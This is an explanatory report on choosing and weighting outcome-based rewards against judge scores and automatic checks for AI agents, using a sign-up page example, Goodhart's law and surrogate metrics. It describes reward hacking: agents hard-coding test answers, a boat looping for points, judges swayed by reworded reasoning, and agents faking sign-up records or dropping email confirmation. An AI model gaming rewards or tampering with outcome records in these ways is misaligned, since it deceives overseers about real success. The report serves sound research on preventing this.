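# Outcome-based rewards against proxy gaming in AI agents, and how to raise their weight over time

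## Outcomes, automatic checks and model judgements as rewards

An outcome reward is a number that developers compute from what happened after an artificial intelligence (AI) agent acted, such as how many people signed up for a service, whether a piece of code was still in use a month later, or whether a forecast came true. Developers can use these numbers to train agents, to decide which of an agent's changes to keep, and to measure how good an agent is. Many other rewards come from automatic tests of the work or from a second AI model that judges it. Those are quicker and cheaper, but an agent can learn to score well on them without doing what people wanted. Outcomes are harder to fake, but they are slow and noisy, and it is often unclear what caused them. Developers therefore have to choose what share of the total reward should come from outcomes (the outcome weight, *w*, between 0 and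 1) and how to raise that share as evidence comes in.

### Agents and reinforcement learning

An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps to complete a task, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a database. It uses the result of each action to choose the next one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an early mistake can spread through the later steps, which makes agents harder to assess than a chatbot that answers one question.

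An agent might be asked to edit the sign-up page of a web service so that more visitors register. It could rewrite the headline, move the button or cut a step from the form. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes an experiment built around this task with simulated visitors. The task is a useful example because there are many ways to raise sign-ups and no single test for a correct page.

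Reinforcement learning trains such an agent by scoring its attempts at a task. Each attempt receives a reward (a single number for how good it was), and an update changes the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Training repeats this many thousands of times. If the agent makes four attempts at the sign-up page, for example, the rewards might be 1, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.5. One common method subtracts the average from each reward and adjusts the model in proportion to the difference. The choices in the first and fourth attempts become a little more likely (+0.5), and those in the second and third a little less likely (−0.5).

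If all four attempts score 0, every difference is 0 and the agent learns nothing, so learning is slow when rewards are rare. The update uses only the score, so an attempt that scored 1 through a trick is reinforced just as strongly as one that scored 1 by doing the task as intended.

### Proxies and proxy gaming

The reward is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal people care about, though ideally it would measure the goal itself. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) gives two examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests (small automatic tests of parts of a program) stands in for working code. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that proxies are used because people's true preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and because qualities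 such as truthfulness have no simple algorithmic definition.

Wang and his co-authors write *r\** for the true value of a piece of work and *r̃* for the proxy reward, and call the difference the proxy gap:

Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

Here *x* is the task and *y* is what the model produced. A gap between the proxy reward and the true value is harmless if it is the same for every attempt, because the proxy still ranks the attempts correctly. If the gap varies, training can favour attempts with a high proxy reward and a low true value.

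*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) gives the standard example, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other players. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to catch them as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the agent scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

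This is proxy gaming, which means scoring higher on the proxy without serving the goal. It is usually called reward hacking when a model learns to do it in training. Rogero traces the pattern from the boat to the agents of 2026, which sometimes hard-code the answers to the tests that check their work.

The game's score was a sensible choice of proxy, since hitting targets and racing well plausibly go together among people who are trying to race. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that some ordinary way of behaving (the "base policy") produces. For a driving agent, the base policy might be typical human driving. Under the paper's definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to behaviour with a lower true reward than the base policy had. This can happen because the correlation holds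 for the base policy's behaviour and can break down as optimisation moves the agent away from it. For example, a judge's ratings of sign-up pages may match registration numbers well across the pages that designers normally write, but poorly predict registrations for the unusual page that an agent produces after thousands of updates.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) showed in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that proxies are rarely impossible to game, however carefully they are designed. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. Across all possible randomised policies, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward can meet this condition only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward is useless as a guide. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how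 often it takes each action in each situation, so every reward function defines a direction in which to shift those frequencies. If two reward functions define different directions, some shift raises the expected total of one and lowers that of the other.

The theorem does not quantify the loss, and a real training run reaches only some of the possible policies, so the theorem does not imply that any particular proxy will fail. It also applies to outcomes. The owner of the web service presumably wants customers who stay and pay, and the sign-up count is a proxy for that.

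### What each reward looks at

OpenAI's post proposed several remedies for the boat, including human feedback, and suggested that a very small amount of it might have kept the agent from going in circles. Human feedback later became a standard part of training. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which response they prefer, and the predicted preference serves as the reward. Developers later replaced many of the people with AI models. As Wang and colleagues put it, the target is then a compressed version of another model's approximation of human values, rather than of the values themselves, and it inherits that model's blind spots.

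A **judge reward** is a score from a model that reads the agent's work, or the agent's account of its work. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training agents that write research reports, the judge receives only the original question, the agent's report and one criterion, plus supporting evidence if the criterion is factual. It returns a whole number from 0 to 4, which the training program divides by 4. Such rubrics make it possible to train on open-ended work that has no single correct answer, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this training depends heavily on the quality of the verifier. For the sign-up page, a judge might read the text and code against a list of criteria (clear headline, visible button, short form) and give it 8 out of 10 before any visitor has seen the page.

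An **executable check** is an automatic test that runs the work or compares it with a known answer. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training a Chinese language model with both executable checks and a reward model. For mathematics problems with a definite result, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, and a rule checked it. For programming problems, a compiler ran test cases. For creative writing and other questions without a definite answer, a reward model judged the response. The developers preferred rules wherever possible because they considered them resistant to manipulation, but later experience with coding agents has cast some doubt on that view. For the sign-up page, a check could be a script that fills in the form, presses the button and looks for a new account in the database. The agent's description of its work doesn't affect the result, but a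 page with a working form that nobody wants to fill in would also pass.

*OpenComputer* (2026) compares two automatic graders with human annotators on 120 tasks in which agents operated ordinary software. Both graders used the same checklist. One was a program that inspected the state of the application after each attempt. The other was an AI judge that read the record of the agent's reasoning and actions, picked out the relevant steps and looked at their screenshots, and could fetch more. The program agreed with the humans on 113 tasks about whether the attempt had succeeded, and the judge agreed on 95. The gap was narrower on single checklist items, where the program agreed 97.3 per cent of the time and the judge 92.2 per cent. Some failed runs look approximately right in a screenshot, and a judge that sees only part of a terminal window has to infer the rest. The comparison probably favours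 the program somewhat, because it was the final version of a checker that the researchers had built for these tasks.

An **outcome reward** is based on the state of the world after the agent acts, as shown in a record that the agent does not write. For the sign-up page, it could be the number of registrations per thousand visitors over the following week, taken from the server's logs. An attractive page or a confident summary changes this reward only if it affects how many visitors register.

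Anthropic illustrates the same distinction with a flight-booking agent. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. This case is on the border between a check and an outcome because it depends on the database. If the database belongs to a real airline, the lookup confirms a real outcome, since a passenger now has a seat. If it is a copy inside a test, the same lookup is an executable check, because nothing has happened outside the test. Park and Choi's simulated visitors are also a borderline case, because a formula stands in for the public, but the agent could not reach or alter the record of sign-ups.

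*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) contrasts "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment, with human "prejudgement", where an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its consequences. Human opinion can be either. An expert who approves of a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging, while a person who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty is supplying a grounded reward. Other examples of grounded rewards in the paper include exam results for a language tutor, and resting heart rate and sleep for a health assistant. The paper's main objection to prejudgement is that it prevents the agent from discovering strategies that the rater fails to appreciate. But a grounded signal can still be a bad proxy. The paper's list also includes likes, visits and profit, and social media has shown the harm that chasing likes can do.

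### Other meanings of "outcome reward"

Much of the technical literature uses "outcome reward" differently from this report. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an outcome reward is 1 if a verifier accepts the final answer and 0 if not, while a process reward adds up scores for the intermediate steps of the reasoning. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of agentic AI, uses the term in the same way and includes the results of running code as outcome rewards. Most of these rewards are what this report calls executable checks.

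A reward based on a model's judgement can also be called an "outcome" reward. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), an "outcome reward model" is any model that scores a complete response, and the score may express human preference or come from a written judgement. Anthropic also calls a product feature "Outcome". In Anthropic's tutorial for the feature, a grader model checks a research brief against a seven-item checklist and looks up every quotation in its source. This grading is careful, but it does not depend on whether anyone used the brief or whether its conclusions turned out to be right.

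The confusion matters because claims about one kind of reward do not carry over to the other. *Beyond Pipelines* describes outcome rewards as low-cost and reliable, which is fair for a mathematics answer that a program can check in a second, but not for a reward based on a week of sign-up data. Here, "outcome reward" always means a reward based on what happened in the world after the agent acted.

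### Training, accepting changes, and evaluation

A reward can be used to train a model, to accept or reject an agent's changes while it works, or to evaluate the agent. In training, the update described earlier uses the reward to change the model's parameters.

An agent can also improve without changes to its model, by accepting or rejecting changes to its scaffolding, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as the prompts, memory, tools and coordinating logic around the model. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) sets out the procedure formally. Let *V(A)* be the average score of system *A* over all the cases it might face. In each round, a proposer offers several modified versions, and a decision rule promotes one of them or keeps the current system. A modified version *B* is a real improvement if *V(B) − V(A)* is positive, but the rule can only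 estimate this difference from a sample of cases. In Park and Choi's sign-up experiment, the agent similarly proposed edits, and a gate kept or discarded each one based on the agent's own claim, a judge's verdict or the simulated sign-ups.

Proxy gaming can happen at a release gate even without training, because picking the highest scorer out of many candidates is itself a form of optimisation. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of AI judges that rate how satisfied simulated users are with an agent, warns developers never to release a system on satisfaction alone, because searching over prompts or models for a higher satisfaction score raises a number that is uncorrelated with success at the task. It recommends running the cheap satisfaction score on every change and a more expensive, verifiable audit when something important changes, such as the judge or the set of candidates.

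The effect of a judge's error can also depend on how the score is used. In *GAUGE*, judges added about 0.75 points on a seven-point scale when the agent's model came from their own provider. At a gate with a fixed pass mark, that bonus can turn a rejection into an acceptance. In training that subtracts the attempts' average score from each attempt's score, the bonus cancels out if it is the same for every attempt.

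In evaluation, the reward is a reported score, and people decide what to do about it. Evaluators often combine scores from several sources. For a customer-service agent, Anthropic suggests checking whether the refund went through, limiting the number of turns, and asking a judge whether the agent showed empathy. Evaluators can combine the scores into a weighted total or require the agent to pass every part.

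These uses differ in how long they can wait for an outcome. An evaluation can run for a month while sign-ups come in. A gate has to accept or reject each edit before the agent builds the next one on top of it. A training run needs rewards for thousands of attempts, and few websites would have enough traffic to test each attempt for a week on its own group of real visitors.

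## The argument that outcomes are harder to fake than judgements

An agent can raise a judge's score by changing what it writes, even if the change helps no one. To raise an outcome reward, it must cause a recorded change in the world. Outcomes are therefore harder to fake than judgements, but only under certain conditions, and they are still an imperfect measure of what people want.

### How the agent's text reaches the reward

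Suppose the agent produces a sign-up page *p* and a written account *a* of what it did. A judge reads both, so its score is a function *J(p, a)*. Visitors see only the page, and the server counts how many of them register, so the outcome reward is *O(p)* plus some chance variation. The agent can therefore change *J* but not *O* by rewriting only its account. The page also contains things that may impress a judge but that no visitor notices, such as code comments explaining why the design reduces friction.

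Training reinforces whatever scores well, so if confident wording adds half a point to *J*, an agent will learn to write more confidently without intending to deceive. Judges do respond to such wording. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), researchers rewrote only the reasoning of web agents, leaving every action and screenshot unchanged, and AI judges passed many more of the failed attempts.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes the same pressure with a cruder score. The researchers trained a model for legal reasoning on a proxy built from surface features such as length, citations and legal jargon. Its answers grew by 87 words on average and clustered at the maximum length. Over the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02, while the true reward averaged 0.03. A good judge looks at much more than length, but training will push the model towards any feature the judge overvalues.

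Judges also lack information, which is a problem even when nobody is trying to persuade them. The judge in Park and Choi's sign-up experiment read the full text of the page, every change to it and its own past verdicts. From these it could work out the page's size and text length, but not how strongly either affected sign-ups, or even in which direction. A formula determined these effects in the experiment, but real visitors are hard to predict too. Park and Choi cite research on online experiments in which, by some reports, about two-thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible failed to improve the target metric or made it worse.

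The data processing inequality, a result from information theory, puts a limit on what such a judge can know. Let *X* be whether sign-ups rose, *T* the text that the judge reads and *J* the score it computes from that text. Then

I(X; J) ≤ I(X; T)

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. However clever the judge is, its score cannot reveal more about *X* than the text does. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, applies this to whether an AI model followed a prescribed procedure, such as opening files one at a time. Nine people who read only the models' text failed to identify any of the 15 sessions in which the model had complied. The limit is less severe for a sign-up page, because the page is what causes visitors to register or leave, so its text carries some information about the result. A better judge can use more of that information, and hindsight feedback (showing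 the judge what happened before it rates the work) adds more. But a judge that reads only the page is always making a forecast.

### Three conditions for the protection to hold

Park and Choi designed their record of sign-ups so that the agent cannot write to it, an independent process produces it, and nobody can establish the result from just the transcript (the log of what the agent wrote and did).

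The argument assumes that the agent cannot write to the record of outcomes. An agent with the database password could insert a thousand registrations, but an agent could also corrupt the count without the password. If it edits the registration page, it may also be able to edit the tracking code so that opening the form counts as a registration. An agent with a web browser could fill in the form repeatedly, and the server would correctly record each account even though no customer had created it.

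Park and Choi blocked the agent's direct access to the record by putting the two on separate networks. Before each run, they placed a secret string on the record's network and confirmed that a trusted machine could fetch it but the agent could not, even with the exact address. They also scanned the agent's output for the string in every cycle and never found it. A real website is harder to seal off because a public form has to accept entries from strangers.

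**An independent process produces the record.** A record can be secure and still contain only the agent's claims. Suppose the agent emails a weekly total to a colleague, who types it into a spreadsheet that the agent cannot open. The agent can still change the reward by emailing a different total.

This condition can also fail when a model plays a customer and reports how satisfied it is. The report is another judgement of the agent's text, although it looks like a user outcome. *GAUGE* converted simulated satisfaction to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted each agent's verified success. For agents built on Mistral and Qwen models, which were among the weakest, satisfaction exceeded success by 0.20 to 0.40. For the strongest agents, the difference was close to zero or negative. A developer who relied on satisfaction would have overrated the weak agents most. For the sign-up page, the equivalent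 mistake would be to ask a model whether it would register and count a "yes" as a registration.

**The grader has to measure the result independently of the agent's transcript.** If it takes the number of sign-ups from the agent's final message, the agent earns the same reward for writing "sign-ups rose by 12 per cent" whether or not they did. The grader has to get the number by querying the database.

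An outcome record adds little when success is visible in the work itself. Park and Choi tested this with a second task, in which the page needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The judge that had made many mistakes about sign-ups made none here. It accepted every edit that met more of the requirements and rejected all the others. A judge is good enough for such a task, though an executable check would probably cost less to run. But if the owner wants registrations, meeting all five requirements isn't enough, because an agent can do that with a page that nobody uses.

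### Goodhart's law

Even when all three conditions hold, the record may be a poor measure of the goal. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it to control something. This became known as Goodhart's law, and people often restate it as the warning that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

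- **Regressional:** The proxy contains some error, so choosing the highest scorer partly selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Similarly, the page with the best judge score out of fifty is probably not as good as its score suggests.
- **Extremal:** Optimisation reaches unusual cases where the proxy and the goal no longer go together, such as a page unlike any that the judge has rated before.
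- **Causal:** The proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Pages with customer testimonials may attract more registrations because good products collect testimonials. Adding a testimonial to a page does not improve the product.
- **Adversarial:** Someone with a different aim works to make the proxy look good, as when a seller floods a shop with fake reviews.

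Outcome rewards help most with the causal and adversarial problems that arise from text. A testimonial earns a reward only if it leads visitors to register, and a persuasive summary earns none. Regressional error remains, because a page can get more registrations in a given week by chance. Extremal failures also remain. Registrations may predict paying customers well across ordinary pages, but not for a page that creates an account for anyone who clicks on it.

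The damage this does depends on the size of the proxy's rare, large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimising the proxy too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the distribution of extreme errors determines which form applies.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this to errors that depend on the goal. They write the proxy as *M = G + ξ*, where *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the error, and represent optimisation as keeping only the cases where *M* exceeds a threshold *m*. If *G* and *ξ* follow normal distributions and *G* varies more than *ξ*, then for large *m* the average true value of the selected cases is approximately

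E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance. If *a* is 4, *b* is 1 and *c* is 0, the average true value is about 0.8*m*. The proxy exaggerates, but raising it still raises the goal.

The result is very different in the second example, where the error is occasionally enormous and tends to be largest when the true value is low. As *m* rises, the average true value of the selected cases falls towards zero. Fake accounts produce this kind of error, because an agent that scripts ten thousand registrations gets a huge count but no customers. Even a small chance that an agent can write to the record can therefore do a lot of damage under strong optimisation.

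### Unhackable proxies

Skalse and colleagues' definition of an unhackable proxy compares pairs of policies, where a policy is a complete way of behaving. Let *J₁(π)* be the expected total of the true reward under policy *π*, and *J₂(π)* the expected total of the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies *π* and *π′* such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, the proxy prefers one policy and the true reward prefers the other. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

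Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. This proxy never gives one set of rooms a higher score than another set that is worth more to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, however, cleaning the attic (worth 1 to the owner) scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (worth 2). Only the first proxy is safe, although both look like reasonable simplifications.

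The same test applies to sign-ups. Suppose that for every thousand visitors to page A, 50 sign up and 30 are still customers after three months, while for every thousand visitors to page B, 80 sign up and 20 are still customers. An owner who wants lasting customers prefers A, but B scores higher on sign-ups, so the sign-up count is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues' impossibility result covers any set of policies in which the agent can adjust its action probabilities slightly in every direction, including the set of all randomised policies. If two rewards each distinguish between at least some of these policies, and are unhackable with respect to each other, they must rank all the policies in the same order. The result also applies to the set of policies that already score well, so restricting attention to those does not help. A sign-up count is therefore completely safe to optimise only if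 it ranks every way of behaving exactly as the owner would, and hardly any real metric will do that.

If the agent instead has a finite list of options, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always a useful unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small technical condition missing from the original statement. The theorem does not guarantee that sign-ups are such a proxy for a given list of pages, but the owner can check the ranking of ten candidate pages and could not check it for every page an agent might ever write. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking means limiting the available policies, controlling the optimisation, or not optimising a reward at all.

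The argument for rewarding outcomes rather than judges' verdicts is that the easiest hacks no longer work, because an agent can't change the outcome just by writing something different. The impossibility result applies to both, so it isn't a reason to prefer either.

*Correlated Proxies* criticises the unhackable standard as too restrictive. Its own test compares the policy that maximises the proxy with an ordinary one, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states this test formally. For the web service, the test is whether the page with the most sign-ups would keep fewer customers than the page a human designer would have written. The owner can at least investigate that by running the two pages side by side.

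### Errors that help or harm training

An error-prone judge is not always worse for training than an accurate reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward errors by how they affect the speed at which the true reward rises. In the simplest version of its model, the push that training gives an output equals the output's current probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward.

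Suppose an agent writes an excellent page 1 per cent of the time, a mediocre page 30 per cent of the time and bad pages otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. Training reinforces each kind of page in proportion to its frequency multiplied by how far its reward exceeds that average. This gives 0.01 × 1.44, or about 0.014, for the excellent page and 0.30 × 1.24, or about 0.37, for the mediocre one. Training therefore reinforces the mediocre page about 26 times as strongly, because the agent writes it more often. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall around the mediocre output for an arbitrarily long time if the best output is rare enough at the start.

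Suppose a judge wrongly gives the mediocre page −1. The average falls to −0.98, leaving only the excellent page above it. This error is **beneficial** because training then moves directly towards the excellent page.

An error is usually **benign** if it leaves a poor output's reward below the average, because training still does not reinforce the output. Errors on outputs that the agent hardly ever produces are also benign, but the longer training runs, the rarer the output must be to guarantee this. A developer who checks a judge on typical pages at the start therefore cannot rely on that check throughout a long run.

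The harmful errors are those that overrate bad work, which can happen when persuasive text raises a judge's score. If a bad page scores higher than the best one, training can end in reward hacking. A smaller error can also do harm if the agent writes the bad page often, because an above-average score can stall training there for a long time.

The theory assumes a simplified model, a single task, and exact knowledge of the average reward. Shang and colleagues also tested one of its predictions on a small language model. Each prompt contained two constraints. One reward gave the model half a point for each constraint it met, and the other gave a full point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended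 to work well. There were exceptions, including cases where partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

Even a perfectly accurate outcome reward can leave an agent stuck on a mediocre page. A judge that is harsh in the right places could help, but such a judge is hard to identify in advance. Shang and colleagues adjusted the usual accuracy measure for reward models to ignore errors that were probably harmless. Across 13 reward models, the adjusted measure was usually a better predictor of the gains from training than the original, but its correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4.

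### Objection: sign-ups are not satisfied customers

A recorded outcome is still a proxy. In Park and Choi's experiment, the agent once removed the step in which new users confirm their email address. Simulated sign-ups rose by 7, so the change was an improvement by that measure. The judge rejected the change because it would only add unverified accounts, and many owners would agree. Park and Choi acknowledge that a narrow outcome can also be gamed.

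Wang and colleagues make the objection more general, arguing that every evaluator compresses a complicated goal into a simple score, so very different pieces of work can receive the same reward. An agent rewarded for sign-ups gets the same credit for a visitor who wanted the service as for one who thought the form was a prize draw.

One reply is that the owner could choose an outcome closer to the goal, such as the number of confirmed accounts still active after 30 days, or a measure that combines sign-ups with refunds and complaints. This would remove the advantage of dropping email confirmation, but the owner would have to wait a month and would have fewer events to count. Problems with an outcome metric are also easier to discover, because unwanted accounts leave traces such as bounced emails and users who never return. The owner can then change the metric. The judge's scores alone don't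 reveal that a page is overrated, so someone has to compare them with outcomes to find the error.

The objection is correct that outcomes can be gamed. But to game a well-protected count, an agent has to get real people to do something, which is usually harder than writing a better description of its work.

### Objection: a judge can see what no metric records

A judge can notice an invented testimonial, a pre-ticked consent box or a form that blind visitors cannot use. None of these necessarily lowers the number of sign-ups, and a misleading page may well raise it. Outcome rewards also leave the agent's methods unsupervised.

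A metric can also miss good work. Park and Choi's outcome gate accepted only edits that increased sign-ups. They point out that such a gate rejects useful maintenance that leaves the count unchanged, as well as any improvement that requires a temporary fall in sign-ups. A person reading the code could see the value of both.

These are good reasons to keep a judge, but not to make its overall opinion the main reward. The judge that was right about email confirmation also rejected two rewrites that increased simulated sign-ups by 15 and 16. It had inferred from circumstantial evidence that they had broken some links. It was more useful for spotting specific problems on the page than for predicting what visitors would do.

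A developer could therefore use the sign-up count as the reward and have the judge only accept or reject pages, based on narrow questions such as whether the page still confirms email addresses. Persuading the judge would then get a page accepted but would not raise its score. If rejections lower the reward during training, however, the agent can still learn to write pages that hide faults from the judge, so people would need to keep checking some of the accepted pages.

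## Noise, delay and attribution in measuring outcomes

A sign-up count can guide an agent only if it shows which pages are better. This is often hard to tell, because sign-ups vary by chance, the most important results can take months to arrive, and a rise may have nothing to do with the agent.

### Noise

Suppose 5.0 per cent of visitors register on the current page and 5.5 per cent would register on the agent's new version. To detect the difference, the owner shows each version to a random half of the visitors and compares the two rates. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, gives the standard formula for the number of visitors that each version needs:

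n = 2 (z + 0.84)² ω / τ²

Here *τ* is the difference the owner wants to detect, and *ω* is the variance between individual visitors. The figure 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Setting *z* to 1.96 gives a two-sided test with a 5 per cent risk of declaring a difference when there is none. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which averages about 0.0497 over the two pages. So

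n = 2 × 2.80² × 0.0497 / 0.005² ≈ 31,000

The test needs about 62,000 visitors in all, which takes two months on a site with 1,000 visitors a day. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) recommends a common shortcut for estimating sample size, which is 16 times the variance divided by the square of the difference to be detected. Because the difference is squared, detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many visitors, or eight months on the same site.

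Many people run tests that are far too small. In slides on online experiments, Kohavi (2022) calculates that a shop where 3.7 per cent of users buy something needs more than 41,642 users per version to detect a 10 per cent relative improvement. He contrasts this with a published test that had 80 users per version and reported a 337 per cent improvement. When a test is too small, only a lucky result is large enough to count as significant, so the "winning" versions usually look better than they are, an effect known as the winner's curse.

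Rewards in training usually come from even smaller samples. If the owner shows the 5.0 and 5.5 per cent pages to 100 visitors each, the better page gets more registrations only about half the time. It ties about one time in eight and otherwise loses, in which case training reinforces the worse page. Over thousands of updates these errors tend to cancel out, as long as the noise isn't biased towards any particular kind of page, so noise mainly slows training. It does more damage at a gate, which accepts or rejects each edit once and may permanently keep one that did well by chance.

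The usual remedies are to collect more data or to measure something less noisy. Chou, who works at Netflix, explains that most changes to a subscription service affect retention too little to detect except in very large experiments. Experimenters therefore also look at engagement, which responds more readily, and Chou's method moves weight from engagement to retention as the experiment grows.

### Delay and surrogate outcomes

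If the owner cares about whether customers stay for three months, and each edit must wait at the gate for that result, only four successive edits can be tested a year. In training, the agent may have changed a lot by the time a reward arrives, so the reward applies to an older version's behaviour.

Online platforms have the same problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The platforms' experiments typically last three days to three months, but they mostly care about results over a quarter or a year. The platforms therefore use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for a late one. For the sign-up page, the surrogate could be whether a new user comes back in the first week.

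The statistician Ross Prentice set out a strict condition for surrogates in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Once the surrogate is known, the treatment must give no further information about the true outcome. In symbols,

W ⊥ Y | S, X

where *W* is the treatment (which page the visitor saw), *Y* the late outcome, *S* the surrogate and *X* what was known about the visitor beforehand. The condition holds if two similar users who behaved identically in their first week are equally likely to stay, whichever page they saw. It fails if one page hides the fact that the free trial ends after 30 days. Users of that page may be just as active in the first week but cancel when the bill arrives.

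*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome. The method uses a dataset that contains both the early measurements and the late outcome, and an experiment that has so far produced only the early measurements. Researchers use the dataset to fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early measurements. They then apply the model to everyone in the experiment and compare the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups.

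This gives the right answer under three assumptions. Treatment must be random, or as good as random after adjusting for known differences. Prentice's condition must hold for the early measurements taken together. And the relationship between early and late outcomes must be the same in both datasets, an assumption Athey and colleagues call comparability.

The researchers tested the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, where 4,405 people could take part and a control group of 1,040 could not. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. They set aside the late results for Riverside and fitted the prediction model on 13,725 people from three other places. They then compared the index with a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

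| Quarters of data used | Naive estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index was close to the nine-year result, while the naive estimate was nearly twice as high because the programme's effect faded. With only one quarter, the index was much too low. The close match at six quarters was also somewhat lucky, because a statistical test rejected comparability at that point. Without Prentice's condition, the data were consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

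A surrogate can also miss almost all of an effect. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) tests a deliberately bad surrogate, earnings from before the programme began, on data from another job-training experiment with 445 participants. The programme could not have changed those earnings, so the surrogate estimate missed 92 per cent of the true effect when outcomes were known for a fifth of the participants. A diagnostic test detected the problem in only 15 per cent of random splits of the data. In samples of this size, people have to rule out bad surrogates by understanding the process, because the statistics often won't reveal them.

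### When people optimise the surrogate

In the 1980s, doctors gave encainide and flecainide to patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which doctors treated as a surrogate for the risk of sudden death. But in a randomised trial of 1,498 patients, 63 of those who took the drugs died within about ten months, compared with 26 in placebo groups of similar size.

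A surrogate can mislead even if it carries the whole effect of a change. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that an unmeasured factor may influence both the early and the late outcome. For example, people with a lot of free time use a service heavily in the first week and also tend to stay. A model fitted to past users then exaggerates how much extra first-week use would improve retention. A change could increase engagement but reduce retention, and the model would predict that both improve.

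Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop considered a case where activity on day 7 had predicted activity on day 60 in past experiments. A team could then raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days. The old correlation came from people who returned because they liked the product, so it would no longer hold. An agent rewarded for first-week visits would have an incentive to do the same thing.

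Most participants nevertheless thought that changes rarely help in the short run and hurt in the long run, and Netflix's records partly support them. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with results after 63 days in 200 experiments. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 per cent of the time. Of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the 14-day prediction, 79 per cent also passed at 63 days, but these were only 65 per cent of all the changes that passed at 63 days. None of the changes it would have launched turned out to be significantly harmful. The comparison is somewhat generous because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days. The people who designed these changes also weren't trying to beat the 14-day prediction.

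The exceptions involve the kind of content that an engagement reward would encourage. Facebook removed some quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

A well-chosen surrogate index can still be a much better target than raw early results. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared policies for choosing which customers to target. Optimising revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. From the second month on, a surrogate index gave estimates of the effect indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months.

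Sigerson and colleagues recommend continuing to run some long experiments and checking the surrogate against them. For a trained agent, those checks have to include pages from late in training, when the agent has had time to learn how to raise the surrogate.

### Attribution

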